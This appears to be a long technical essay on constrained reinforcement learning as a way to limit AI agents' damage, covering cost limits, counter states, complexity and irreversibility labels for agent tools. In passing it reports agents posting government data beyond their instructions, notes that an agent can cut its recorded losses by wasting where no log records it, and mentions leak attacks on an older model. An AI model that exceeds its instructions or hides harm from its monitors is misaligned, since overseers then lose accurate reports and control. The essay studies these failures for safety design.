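Some harms depend on the highest cost at any one moment, not on the total over time. A server, for example, crashes when its load exceeds its capacity, no matter how idle it was before. In such cases the quantity to limit is the highest cost during the run, max(c₀, …, c_{T−1}). *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that in many applications a limit on the cumulative cost cannot replace a limit on this peak.

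An alarm for large losses in a single step can miss damage that adds up. In the running example, no step loses more than one unit, so an alarm triggered by a two-unit loss in one step would never go off, however much was wasted in total. A limit of 120 units on the total loss would still allow a loss of 100 units in one step.

Limiting the maximum cost instead of the sum still involves averaging over runs. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) adds a variable that records the largest cost so far, and limits its expected value at the end of the run. If policy B loses its 10,000 units in a single step, its expected maximum is 100, the same as its expected total. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an expected maximum of little use for strict rules when outcomes are random. They describe a version in which the cost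 is 1 in a bad state and 0 elsewhere. The maximum over a run is then 1 if the run ever enters a bad state and 0 if not, so its expected value is the reach probability.

### Discounting

Many papers limit a discounted total, in which a loss at step t counts only γᵗ times its size, with γ a little below 1:

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) puts its chance constraints on a discounted total as well. Researchers usually discount for mathematical reasons, because it keeps infinite sums finite and helps learning algorithms converge. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) sets its limit, a discounted budget, by dividing a permitted rate of dangerous actions by 1 − γ. With a rate of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the budget is 0.1/0.01 = 10.

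This conversion assumes that the losses are spread evenly over the run. If an agent loses nothing for 500 steps and then one unit at each of the next 500, it has lost 500 units, but its discounted total is about 0.65, well within the budget of 10. If it kept losing one unit per step forever, the discounted total would barely change, while the long-run average would be one unit per step, ten times the permitted rate. Yu, Bae and Lee point out more generally that a limit on discounted cost need not enforce the corresponding limit on the average.

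An agent that minimises discounted cost has a reason to delay costs. In an example from *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021), an agent has to reach a target and must incur a cost to get there. The longer it waits, the less that cost counts, so it stays where it is for as long as possible. No policy is optimal, because waiting a little longer always lowers the discounted cost.

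Discounting can be reasonable for money, because a sum due next year is worth less than the same sum today. But 1% per tool call is not a realistic interest rate, and records wiped at step 700 are as lost as records wiped at step 1. A modeller can train an agent on discounted costs and still judge it by the undiscounted total, as Tetteh and Fleming do.

### Recovery

The total D treats every loss as permanent, but some damage heals. Suppose an agent leaves clutter on a shared disk and a cleaning program removes a fixed share ρ of it at each step. The amount present, L, then changes according to

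Lₜ₊₁ = (1 − ρ) · Lₜ + cₜ

The clutter stops growing, on average, when the program removes as much as the agent adds. If c̄ is the average loss per step, this happens at the level c̄/ρ. With the running example's c̄ of 0.1 and a ρ of 1%, that level is 10 units. The clutter reaches about 6.3 units after 100 steps and stays near 10 from a few hundred steps onwards, however long the agent runs. Without cleaning, the average would be 10 units after 100 steps, 100 after 1,000 and 1,000 after 10,000.

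If the program removes a fixed amount at each step instead of a fixed share, the clutter can still grow without limit. For example, if it can remove only 0.05 units per step, half of what the agent adds, the clutter grows half as fast as it would with no removal, but it never stops growing. Damage that can heal will therefore keep adding up unless repairs keep pace with it.

The healing formula with ρ = 1% uses the same weights as discounting with γ = 0.99, but in the opposite order. Healing gives full weight to the latest losses and progressively less to older ones, while discounting gives full weight to the earliest losses and progressively less to later ones. A modeller who uses discounting to represent recovery therefore applies the weights in the wrong order.

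McMahan and Zhu represent recovery by negative losses, as when a car refuels, so the order of events matters. Suppose an organisation with a loss limit of 120 loses 130 units and then earns back 50. Its final loss of 80 satisfies a limit on the final total, but it violates an anytime constraint because the total reached 130 along the way. That is the correct result if creditors closed the organisation down at that point. Piribauer and Baier describe the related energy objective, which concerns the probability that a system never runs out of a resource that it both consumes and regains.

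Negative losses make sense only if the gain repairs the same damage. This condition can fail in language model training, where a safe response to one user may offset a dangerous response to another without undoing its harm. *Safe RLHF* (2023) started from the requirement that every response be harmless, found this too difficult to guarantee, and limited the expected cost instead. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) objects that the negative costs of safe responses can then cancel out the positive costs of unsafe ones, which it calls "safety compensation". Once a model met the limit on average, further training under that limit made it no safer, although it still often gave unsafe responses. Training with a constraint on each response did reduce the number of unsafe ones.

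### A sudden harm written as an average cost

Constrained MDPs are convenient, so people also use them for harms that do not accumulate. Suppose a modeller assigns the loss of the records a cost of 10,000 units and limits the expected total cost to 120. An agent that incurs no other costs may then destroy the records in 1.2% of its runs and still comply. If a shortcut that destroys them earns extra reward, a reward-maximising agent will take it as often as the limit permits. McMahan and Zhu remark that limits on expectations typically call for randomised policies, and here the best policy would amount to choosing at random before each run whether to destroy the records. Raising the cost to a million units lowers the permitted rate to 0.012%, but no finite cost lowers it to zero.

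Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) made a criticism of this kind in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that expected costs average the danger at one state over the whole run. A self-driving car has to keep a safe distance at every moment, because a single lapse can cause a collision even if the average distance is safe. They replaced the sum of costs with the worst violation at any time in the run, and required it to be zero or less from every starting state where some policy can achieve this. In the remaining states, either the constraint is already violated or a violation can no longer be avoided. In one of their tests, a simulated drone had to follow a circular path while staying within a band of permitted heights. Their method learned to stay inside the band and follow the path closely, while a method with an expected-cost limit earned more reward by leaving the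 band.

The criticism is right about graded costs with a positive budget, but it does not apply to every constrained MDP. Ganai and colleagues trace the weakness to the fact that the budget is positive. If the cost is 1 in a bad state and 0 elsewhere, and the budget is zero, the constraint becomes

E[number of steps spent in a bad state] = 0

A count of bad states entered is never negative, so its average can be zero only if, with probability 1, the agent never enters one, which is the strict rule. Castellano and colleagues use this equivalence in a proof. McMahan and Zhu likewise describe avoiding dangerous states as a special case of expected-cost constraints, with yes/no costs and a budget of zero.

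The strict rule has practical difficulties of its own. In the running example every step has a 0.01% hazard, so no run of any length meets a zero budget. The rule also causes trouble for a learning algorithm that penalizes damage with a multiplier λ. Average damage can't fall below zero, so the algorithm never lowers λ, and if some risk is unavoidable, λ grows without limit. Yu, Ma and colleagues had the same problem in their method at states from which no policy can avoid a violation, so they capped the multiplier.

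A modeller who has to accept some risk can keep the yes/no cost and set a small positive budget δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this keeps the reach probability at or below δ, provided that there is no discounting. The reason is an inequality that Wachi and colleagues also use:

Pr(the run ever enters a bad state) ≤ E[number of steps spent in a bad state]

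The two sides can differ greatly if the bad state is absorbing, because the agent then incurs the cost again at every remaining step. In the running example, the left side is 0.095 and the right side is about 48, so a sensible budget for one would be useless for the other. Counting the cost only once, on entry to the bad state, makes the two sides equal, so a budget of 0.01 caps the reach probability at exactly 1%.

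A bad state can therefore always be written as a cost, but the reverse is harder. *FISAR* (2020) notes that when an agent is allowed a certain amount of violation over a whole run, nobody can divide that amount among the individual steps in advance, because whether the next unit of waste is acceptable depends on how much the agent has already wasted.

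## Turning a damage limit into a bad state

A modeller can turn a damage limit into a bad state by adding the running total of damage to each state. This gives counter states of the form (s, c), where s is a state of the original model and c is the damage so far. The modeller can then mark every counter state with c above the limit as bad, and the backward recursion works for the waste as it does for the records.

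### The construction

The construction needs losses that are whole numbers and never negative. Haase and Kiefer point out that there is no need to keep track of totals above the limit, so the modeller can merge all of them into one state, here called Over. With d for the limit and T for the horizon, the steps are:

1. The run starts in (s₀, 0).
2. Suppose that action a in state s leads to s′ with a loss of k, with some probability. In the new model, the same action leads from (s, c) to (s′, c + k) with the same probability, as long as c + k is at most d.
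3. If c + k is more than d, the action leads to Over instead. Over is absorbing, and it is the only bad state.
4. The backward recursion runs for T rounds on the new model. The value at (s₀, 0) is the answer.

In a small example, each step has a 10% chance of losing one unit, the limit is one unit, and the run lasts three steps. If only the damage matters, there are just three counter states. Apart from the first row and the Over column, each entry below is 0.1 times the previous row's value for one more unit lost, plus 0.9 times that row's value for the same damage.

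| Steps left | Nothing lost | One unit lost | Over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.271 | 1 |

The chance of exceeding the limit is 2.8%. The binomial formula gives the same result, because there are three ways to lose exactly two units, each with probability 0.009, and the probability of losing all three is 0.001.

For the running example, the same recursion gives 1.7%, as the binomial formula did earlier. Unlike the formula, it does not require the steps to be independent or to have equal chances of a loss. It can handle an agent that gets stuck in a faulty loop, or one that becomes more careful after a loss, provided that the chances depend only on the counter state and the action. It can also handle both of the organisation's catastrophes at once, giving a reach probability of 11.1% if the modeller marks both Over and the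 loss of the records as bad.

### Why the two probabilities are equal

Fix a policy, and take any run of the original model. Write the damage so far next to each state. As long as the damage is at most d, the result is a run of the new model, and step 2 gives each of its steps the same probability as before. If the damage first exceeds d at some step, the new run enters Over at that step. Losses are never negative, so the damage can't fall back, and the original run ends with D > d. If the damage never exceeds d, the original run ends with D ≤ d and the new run never enters Over. Adding up the probabilities of the matching runs gives

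Pr(D > d) = Pr(the run enters Over within T steps)

The equality also holds for the worst case over all policies. A policy in the new model can depend on the damage so far, and so can a policy with memory in the original model, because it can add up the losses in its transcript.

The proof fails if some losses are negative, because a run that enters Over stays there even if later negative losses bring its final total back within the limit. The probability of reaching Over is then the probability of breaking an anytime constraint, which requires the running total to stay within the limit at every step. To judge the final total instead, the modeller has to keep tracking the total after it exceeds the limit.

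The counter also changes the best policy, as a small example from Haase and Kiefer shows. An agent first loses one unit or three, with equal probability. It then chooses between a certain loss of three and a gamble that loses either one unit or six, again with equal probability. The limit is five. After losing one unit, the agent should accept the certain loss and finish with a total loss of four. After losing three, the certain loss would take it to six, so it should gamble. This policy stays within the limit in three runs out of four. A policy that ignores the first loss does so in only half of the runs, whichever option it picks and however it randomises. So an agent that maximises its chance of staying within a limit will gamble when the certain loss would exceed that limit, even though the gamble has the higher expected loss.

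### From a bad state back to a damage limit

The reverse translation uses the one-off cost described earlier, which is 1 when a run first enters a bad state and 0 otherwise, and sets the damage limit at zero. Then

Pr(D > 0) = E[D] = reach probability

If a run can leave a bad state and come back, the model also needs a yes-or-no variable that records whether the run has already entered a bad state. This variable at most doubles the number of states, regardless of the horizon.

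### Counting the states

Turning a damage limit into a bad state takes far more computation. In the running example, the counter has 122 values (0 to 120, plus "over"), so the 20 states become 20 × 122 = 2,440. Merging the 20 states marked "over" into one leaves 2,421, but a modeller may prefer to keep them separate to see, for example, whether an agent that overspent also wiped the records. Each of the 2,440 states can lead to at most 40 states in one step, because there are 20 next states, each with or without a loss. A run of 1,000 steps therefore takes just under 100 million multiplications, which is still quick on a laptop.

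An organisation may want to limit several kinds of damage, such as lost money, staff hours and customers. Three counters of the same size give 20 × 122³ states, or about 36 million, and each further counter multiplies the number by 122. A checker can often avoid building such a large model, because the chance of breaking at least one of three limits is at most the sum of the chances of breaking each one. Each of those chances can be computed with a single counter, so three models of 2,440 states are enough for this bound, which also holds for the worst case over all policies. They are not enough to find the best policy, because an agent that is short of money but has staff hours to spare should act differently from one in the opposite position.

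Large limits also require a lot of memory. A limit of one million dollars, counted in cents, gives a hundred million counter values and about two billion states. Storing the probabilities alone takes 16 gigabytes at eight bytes each. The limit itself takes only 27 bits to write down, but adding a decimal digit to it multiplies the number of states by ten.

Many of these states may never occur. McMahan and Zhu build their counter states forwards from the start, adding only the totals that permitted actions can produce. If every loss in the example is a multiple of $50, only 20,001 totals up to a million dollars are possible, and the model has about 400,000 states instead of two billion. The precision of the losses matters, rather than the size of the limit. McMahan and Zhu prove that planning takes polynomial time if the number of digits needed to state the costs grows only logarithmically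 with the size of the model.

### Whether a faster method exists

Computer scientists measure an algorithm's running time against the length of its input, and the length of a limit is its number of digits. The counter construction takes time polynomial in the value of the limit but exponential in its number of digits, which they call pseudo-polynomial time. Haase and Kiefer investigated whether any method could more quickly decide if the total loss on reaching a final state meets a given condition with at least a given probability. The condition can be a single limit, such as "at most 120", or a combination of limits, such as "at most 120 but not at most 119", which means exactly 120.

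Their answers use complexity classes. NP contains the problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. PP contains those that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly more than half the time, even if only barely. PSPACE contains those solvable with polynomial memory, and EXP those solvable in exponential time. Each class includes the ones before it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

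| | No state can recur | States can recur |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | PP-complete | PP-hard, but probably easier than PSPACE-complete |
| Agent chooses actions | PSPACE-complete | EXP-complete for combined limits; at least PSPACE-hard for a plain limit |

The problem is hard even when the policy is fixed. Suppose an agent does 60 jobs, each with an independent 50% chance of causing a loss, and the size of the loss differs from job to job. The chance of exceeding the limit is the share of the 2⁶⁰ possible combinations of losses that add up to more than the limit. Checking exactly whether that share is above a threshold amounts to counting the combinations that exceed the limit.

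An estimate is much easier to get. A checker can simulate 10,000 runs, add up the losses in each, and count how many exceed the limit. In the running example, this would estimate the 1.7% probability to within about a quarter of a percentage point, at 95% confidence, without any counter states. Hardness results for a fixed policy therefore matter mainly when the true probability is very close to the permitted one. But simulation alone can't establish the worst case over all policies, because someone would first have to find the worst policy.

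For a fixed policy with recurring states, Haase and Kiefer had shown only that polynomial memory (PSPACE) suffices. Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey (2016), in *Efficient Quantile Computation in Markov Chains via Counting Problems for Parikh Images*, lowered this bound to the counting hierarchy, a family of classes built on PP that most researchers believe to be smaller than PSPACE. A run's total loss and its probability depend on how often each kind of step occurs, not on the order of the steps, so they count the possible orders by adapting a known formula from graph theory. The binomial formula in the running example is a simple case, with C(1000, k) possible orders.

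EXP-completeness is the strongest of these results, but it doesn't directly cover the organisation's limit of 120 units, because Haase and Kiefer's proof uses a game in which one player tries to bring a total to an exact number. They left open whether a plain limit is equally hard. They also proved EXP-completeness for a problem closer to what an organisation wants from an agent. In it, each step adds to two totals, such as damage and useful work, and the question is whether some policy is certain to keep the first within a limit and bring the second up to a minimum. Neither total has to hit an exact number. So deciding whether an agent can stay within a damage limit is provably hard, in the worst case, once the specification also requires a minimum amount of work.

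Long horizons cause similar trouble for specifications that name only a bad state. A horizon is a limit on a total that grows by 1 at every step, and a horizon of 1,000,000 steps takes only seven digits to write. In *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) studied an agent that maximises its chance of reaching a given state within a horizon written this way. They showed that deciding whether a particular first action is best is EXP-complete. They left open how hard it is to decide whether the maximum chance exceeds a given threshold, which is what a checker would need to decide for a bad state.

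Finding the smallest sufficient reserve is not much harder than checking whether one limit is enough. Haase and Kiefer use binary search, checking whether half of the range is enough, then a quarter or three quarters depending on the result, and so on. For a reserve of up to a million dollars, measured in cents, this takes 27 checks.

### Choosing the best jobs within a limit

McMahan and Zhu consider an agent that must never exceed its limit and should earn as much reward as possible. They prove that this problem is NP-hard by showing that it includes the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. At each step, the agent can accept or decline a job. Accepting earns a known reward and causes a known loss, while declining has no effect. The best policy accepts exactly the jobs that correspond to the most valuable set of items. Random choices don't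 help, because the agent can replace any random choice with whichever of its options leads to the most reward. The problem is therefore hard even with a single state, two actions and no uncertainty.

Finding a policy that respects two limits at once is NP-hard, even if the policy's reward doesn't matter. Deciding whether the agent can be certain of staying within a single limit is easy, provided that losses are never negative.

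McMahan and Zhu's remedy is to relax the limit slightly. For any margin ε, their algorithm finds a policy that earns at least as much as the best strictly compliant one and exceeds the limit by at most ε. It runs in polynomial time if no single loss is too large compared with the limit or the size of the model. The algorithm rounds running totals down to a coarser scale, leaving fewer distinct totals.

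In the million-dollar example, rounding every loss down to whole dollars cuts the two billion states to 20 million. Over 1,000 steps, the rounded total is at most $1,000 too low, which is 0.1% of the limit. Rounding up instead gives the checker a guarantee. The rounded total is then never too low, so if it stays within the limit, the actual total does too. However, the checker will also reject a few acceptable runs.

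### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, computer scientists often took NP-hardness as a sign that a problem needs exponential time. This inference relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the hypothesis that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for the variables satisfies a logical formula made of clauses with three variables each.

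Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the exponential time hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the algorithm. OpenAI announced its own refutation at about the same time. Szeider notes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that every lower bound that assumed the hypothesis can no longer rely on it. The refutation does not settle whether P equals NP, and NP-hardness still rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unless they are equal. But the hypothesis can no longer be used to argue from NP-hardness that McMahan and Zhu's problem takes exponential time.

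EXP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, and no future discovery about 3-SAT can change that. This follows without any unproved assumptions, because some problems in EXP provably have no such algorithm and an EXP-complete problem is at least as hard as those. The PP- and PSPACE-completeness results don't rule out a polynomial-time algorithm, since nobody has proved that these classes are larger than P.

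The refutation makes no difference to anyone who has to check an agent now. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer can store. The counter construction remains the practical method, and it is fast with a limit of 120.

### Gains, losses and the Positivity problem

CVaR, the average damage over the worst runs, needs a different counter because it depends on how far a run exceeds the limit, and merging all high totals into Over discards that information. *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes* (Piribauer and Baier, 2020) shows that the counter can still be finite if no loss is negative. In that case, the best policy stops depending on how much has been lost once the total passes a saturation point, so the counter only has to reach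 that point. The computation takes pseudo-polynomial time.

This method stops working if the agent can both gain and lose. Piribauer and Baier prove that deciding whether any policy achieves a given CVaR is then at least as hard as the Positivity problem. That problem asks whether every number is zero or more in a sequence where a fixed rule computes each number from the few before it. In the Fibonacci sequence, for example, each number is the sum of the previous two.

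An algorithm for the Positivity problem would also solve the Skolem problem, which asks whether any number in the sequence is exactly zero. The general case has been open for almost a century, and even the case where the rule uses only the last four numbers was fully settled only recently, according to *Completing the picture for the Skolem Problem on order-4 linear recurrence sequences* (Bacik, 2025). MPI-SWS's 2026 slides, *skolem enigma*, still describe the general case as open. So nobody has an algorithm that is sure to find the best CVaR when damage can heal, and there may not be one.

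The difficulty comes from runs of unlimited length, in which the total can drift arbitrarily far in either direction. If a run lasts 1,000 steps and each step changes the total by at most one unit, the total stays between −1,000 and 1,000. The running example then needs 20 × 2,001 = 40,020 counter states, a manageable number. An organisation that allows for recovery should therefore fix a horizon.

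### Expected totals

The counter works because each run either exceeds the limit or doesn't. But no single run can break a limit on the expected total, because the agent may lose 300 units in one run and still comply if it loses little in the others. A modeller could still try to enforce such a limit within each run by tracking the remaining budget and forbidding any action whose expected future losses exceed it.

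*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) shows that this works when nothing is random and fails otherwise. Suppose the agent has a damage limit of 10 and takes an action that does no immediate damage. With equal probability, the action leads to a good state, from which the agent can finish without doing damage, or to a bad one, from which finishing does at least 20. The lowest expected damage is 10, so the action is permitted. In the bad state, the limit is still 10, so no action is permitted and the agent has to exceed it. In the good state, the limit is also still 10, and the agent may do that much damage. If it does, the expected total is at least (20 + 10)/2 = 15, which breaks the original limit.

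Their repair changes how the budget is updated. Let V(s) be the lowest expected future cost from state s, and Q(s, a) the lowest expected cost if the agent takes action a first. Leaving out discounting, an agent with budget δ that takes action a and arrives in s′ receives the new budget

δ′ = V(s′) + δ − Q(s, a)

The new budget is the amount needed from the new state onwards, plus whatever was to spare before. In the example there was nothing to spare, so the new budget is 20 in the bad state and 0 in the good one, and the expected total is exactly 10.

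The rule works in general because Q(s, a) is the immediate damage c plus the average of V(s′), so the average new budget is δ − c, the old budget minus the damage from the step. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that if some policy can meet the limit, an agent following this rule always has a permitted action and its expected total damage stays within the limit. The rule can also exclude policies that would have met the limit, so the agent may earn less reward than it could.

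In a small grid world, the loss of reward was slight when movement was unreliable and disappeared as movement became reliable. Brahmanage and Kumar also tested the method on 38 simulated control tasks, where it had to learn V and Q from recorded data, so the proof does not strictly apply. In each of the three groups of tasks, the average cost was between 57% and 81% of the limit. One competing method also stayed within the limit on average in all three groups, but it earned much less reward in simulated driving and about the same in the other two.

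This repaired budget is a kind of counter, but it doesn't measure damage. It rises when the agent has bad luck, so an unlucky run is allowed to do more harm than a lucky one. That suits an operator if expected total harm is the right measure, but it doesn't suit an organisation with a fixed reserve.

### Long-run averages

A limit on the average loss over an endless run cannot be turned into a bad state because, as the ghost monitor illustrated, no finite log can show that the agent has broken it. An agent that wastes one unit at each of its first 1,000 steps can still bring its long-run average down to zero by wasting nothing afterwards.

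Boker and colleagues show that other measures are easier to check. In a system that answers requests, one slow answer refutes the claim that the longest response time is at most five seconds, and one fast answer refutes the claim that the shortest is at least five. In a discounted total, later steps count for so little that a long enough log refutes any claim that puts the total too high or too low.

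An organisation that wants to limit the rate of loss can instead set a limit per period, such as 120 units in any 1,000 consecutive steps. It can use a log to show that the agent broke this rule. But the state must record when each loss happened, so that old losses can drop out of the total, and there are more than 10¹⁵⁰ ways to distribute up to 120 losses over 1,000 steps. Resetting the counter every 1,000 steps requires far fewer states. The state then needs only the count and the position within the period, which makes 20 × 122 × 1,000 = 2.44 million states. This rule is weaker, however, because an agent could lose 120 units at the end of one period and another 120 at the start of the next without breaking the rule.

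### Damage the checker cannot observe

The construction assumes the counter goes up whenever a loss occurs. In practice, the checker may learn of a loss late, such as when the invoice arrives, or never. Suppose that in the running example the log records each loss with 90% probability, independently of the others. The true total still exceeds 120 in 1.7% of runs, but the recorded total exceeds 120 in only about 0.06%. A checker who raises the alarm at 121 recorded losses would therefore miss more than nine out of ten breaches.

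If it is known how much is missing, the checker can lower its alarm threshold to 108 recorded losses, but it will then raise some false alarms. More generally, the checker can replace the single running total with a probability for each possible total and update these probabilities as entries arrive. The situation is then a partially observable MDP, and questions about such models are typically undecidable when the horizon is unlimited.

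No correction of this kind is reliable if the agent's own behaviour affects which losses appear in the log. An agent trained to keep the recorded total low can do so by wasting less or by wasting resources where nobody keeps a record. The calculated probability of reaching Over would then be correct for the recorded damage but provide little information about the real damage.

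## Destructive actions and self-exfiltration as bad states

In the running example, the catastrophic act is unrecoverable by assumption. After a real deletion, someone has to find out whether the data can be recovered, and the answer can change. A hosting company may find a forgotten copy of the records, or the only backup may turn out to be unreadable when the organisation tries to use it.

### What "irreversible" leaves open

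A harm is irreversible if a specified party, with the means it has, cannot restore a specified condition within a specified time. People who call a harm irreversible usually don't state the party, means, condition or time. Suppose an agent deletes a clinic's patient records, and the only other copy is on week-old tapes in a warehouse, which would take three days to restore. The records are gone for the doctor on duty tonight, but the deletion is only a nuisance to an auditor who needs them next month. The clinic can restore the records from the tapes, but the agent can't because it has no access to the warehouse. The tapes also lack the last week of entries, so the deletion is reversible for the clinic only if it accepts that gap.

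The same terms matter for much larger harms. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate disasters from which humanity recovers from three permanent endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent loss of human influence over the future. They require recovery to meet the analyst's chosen time criteria, but not to restore today's institutions or technologies. Far more disasters would count as irreversible if recovery required restoring the old institutions.

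Even with a single file, it is easy to choose the wrong state to restore. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, let an agent edit a file, had someone else edit it afterwards, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. In all eight trials, this returned the file to its original state but erased the other person's work. Merging the versions instead removed the agent's edit and kept the later work if the two edits were in separate paragraphs. If they were on the same line, the merge program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created restored the database's original state, but also deleted a row that someone had since added to the table.

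A repair should usually aim for the state that would exist if the agent had not acted, including everything other people have done since. A checker who only compares the state before the mistake with the state after the repair would record a repair that erased other people's later work as a perfect recovery.

### Irreversible acts that do little harm, and grave harms that pass

In September, Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI agents had taken publicly available information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet, which went beyond their instructions. A public post can't be reliably undone, since others may have read or copied it, but this information was already public. A checker who marks every irreversible act as a bad state would put this post in the same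 category as the loss of the only copy of the records.

A payment company's systems might fail for a day. By the next morning the company has fully restored them and every account is correct, but shops have lost a day's trade and some customers have missed their rent. Waghmare and Sufi warn about cases like this, in which an action does serious harm before anyone can compensate for it. An organisation that wants to prevent such an outage has to classify it as a bad state because of its severity, and record it with a yes-or-no variable that stays at "yes" after the repair.

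Whether an agent's action can be undone also depends on what was lost. If an agent deletes a database that has a tested backup, the organisation may be able to restore it within the hour. If an agent sends a confidential message to a customer, deleting the message afterwards doesn't restore secrecy, because the customer still knows what it said. A specification that requires backups therefore protects against data loss but not against leaks.

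### A probability of non-recovery

A yes-or-no label discards the difference between a backup that nearly always works and one that nobody has ever tested. The alternative is to give each harm a probability of non-recovery, ν:

ν = Pr(the named party has not restored the named condition by the deadline, given that the harm has occurred)

The hazard of a lasting loss is then the hazard of the harm multiplied by ν. Suppose the running example's 0.01% is the chance that the agent will delete the records at each step, and a backup restores them nine times out of ten. Then ν is 0.1, the hazard of a lasting loss is 0.001%, and the chance of one over 1,000 steps falls from 9.5% to about 1%. To achieve the same without a backup, the organisation would have to make the agent ten times less likely to delete the records, which is probably harder.

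That calculation assumes the agent cannot reach the backup. Suppose instead that in 30% of deletions it wipes the backup too, perhaps because the same password opens both. Then ν = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and the chance of a lasting loss over the run is about 3.6%. The state should include whether the backup still exists, because the risk from every later deletion depends on it.

An organisation can estimate ν by running recovery drills. If it restores its records successfully in 20 independent drills out of 20, it can say with 95% confidence that ν is below 14%. To show with the same confidence that ν is below 1%, it would need 299 consecutive successes. Few organisations will run that many drills, so most claims that a harm is reversible rest on much weaker evidence than people suppose. For harms that nobody can rehearse, such as the leak of a trade secret, ν has to be estimated by judgement.

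If the specification needs a yes-or-no label, the modeller can choose a threshold and call a harm irreversible if ν exceeds, say, 0.05. The label then depends explicitly on the deadline. With the clinic's tapes, ν is 1 for tonight, so the harm is labelled irreversible, but it is perhaps 0.02 for next month, which is below the threshold.

Insurance researchers Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) use a different graded measure in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*. They score each action in an agent's log by multiplying its irreversibility, α, by a weighted sum of four other factors: how much the action can affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the run it comes, and how clearly a loss could be attributed to it. An action with α = 0 therefore scores zero. When they removed α from the score, its rank correlation fell from 0.948 to 0.751, a larger drop than for any other factor.

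This shows that their scheme relies heavily on irreversibility, but it is weak evidence about real losses, because insurers have not yet settled any claims for losses caused by AI agents and the loss figures come from rules that Xu and colleagues wrote. On 5,000 recorded coding runs, the score distinguished risky runs only moderately well (0.637 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Also, α is not a probability. Their rules assign it based on the type of action and the customer, so a restoration drill can show that a given ν is wrong but cannot do the same for α.

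### Five classes of tool calls

*Can You Undo It?* is the most detailed attempt so far to label the actions of current agents. Waghmare and Sufi defined five classes and, with AI assistance, assigned one to each of 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside software.

| Class | What recovery takes | Tools |
|---|---|---|
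| R0, no effect | Nothing outside has changed | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact prior state | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | 115 |

A prior state can be restored exactly only if someone recorded it in full, the actor can already write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may satisfy only the first of these conditions.

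These conditions specify the party, its means and the condition to restore, which are three of the four hidden terms. The fourth, time, is an optional entry in each tool's record. The party is whoever is acting, in practice the agent with its existing permissions, and this matters when turning the classes into bad states. If the specification defines irreversible as what the agent can't undo by itself, both R3 and R4 count, for a total of 154 tools. An organisation with competent staff can repair much of what falls into R3, so the total is closer to 115 if the specification uses what the organisation can't undo.

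Even with written definitions, the draft labels often changed on review. Sufi, one of the two authors, checked 150 of the tools and rated 148. These ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six. The number of tools in R4 rose from 34 to 65, and the number in R1 fell from 31 to two.

The 51% match rate is not a fair measure of agreement between people, and it is weak evidence about the accuracy of the other labels. For 139 of the ratings, the reviewer approved an AI system's proposals in batches, and the sample deliberately included every tool in R1 and R2, where disagreement was most likely. The reasons for the differences are more useful. The reviewer's ratings and the draft's rested on different assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change, who could do the repair, and whether to count a repair that might fail. Whoever draws the set of bad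 states has to write down these hidden terms before labelling anything, or two careful people will draw sets that differ by a factor of two.

Toolmakers' labels cannot replace the registry's classifications. MCP lets toolmakers attach hints such as "read-only" or "destructive" to a tool. When translated into the five classes, these hints differed from the registry for 118 of the 481 tools that Waghmare and Sufi could compare. Ten tools in R4 had a read-only hint.

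"Read-only" is a risky category because an agent that has read confidential data can leak it by requesting a web page. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. A rule requiring approval before each write would have applied to 18 of these actions. A rule that also treated web requests as possible leaks once the agent had read data would have required approval for the other 11 too, with only nine more approval requests over 1,209 harmless runs. The scoring by Xu and colleagues would miss such leaks, because it gives a read-only action an α of zero and so can never count it as a loss. A state description has to record whether the agent has read anything confidential, since otherwise the same web request looks equally safe before and after.

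Some tools, such as one that closes a browser tab, are harmless in some states and destructive in others. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and tried to get the text back. Reopening the tab restored drafts in plain text boxes in their Chromium and Firefox set-ups but not in Safari. Drafts in a rich-text editor came back in none of the three, while drafts that the page saved after every keystroke came back in all of them. The bad set therefore has to consist of states, or of actions in particular states, and a list of forbidden tools is only a rough substitute.

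### Data that agents have destroyed

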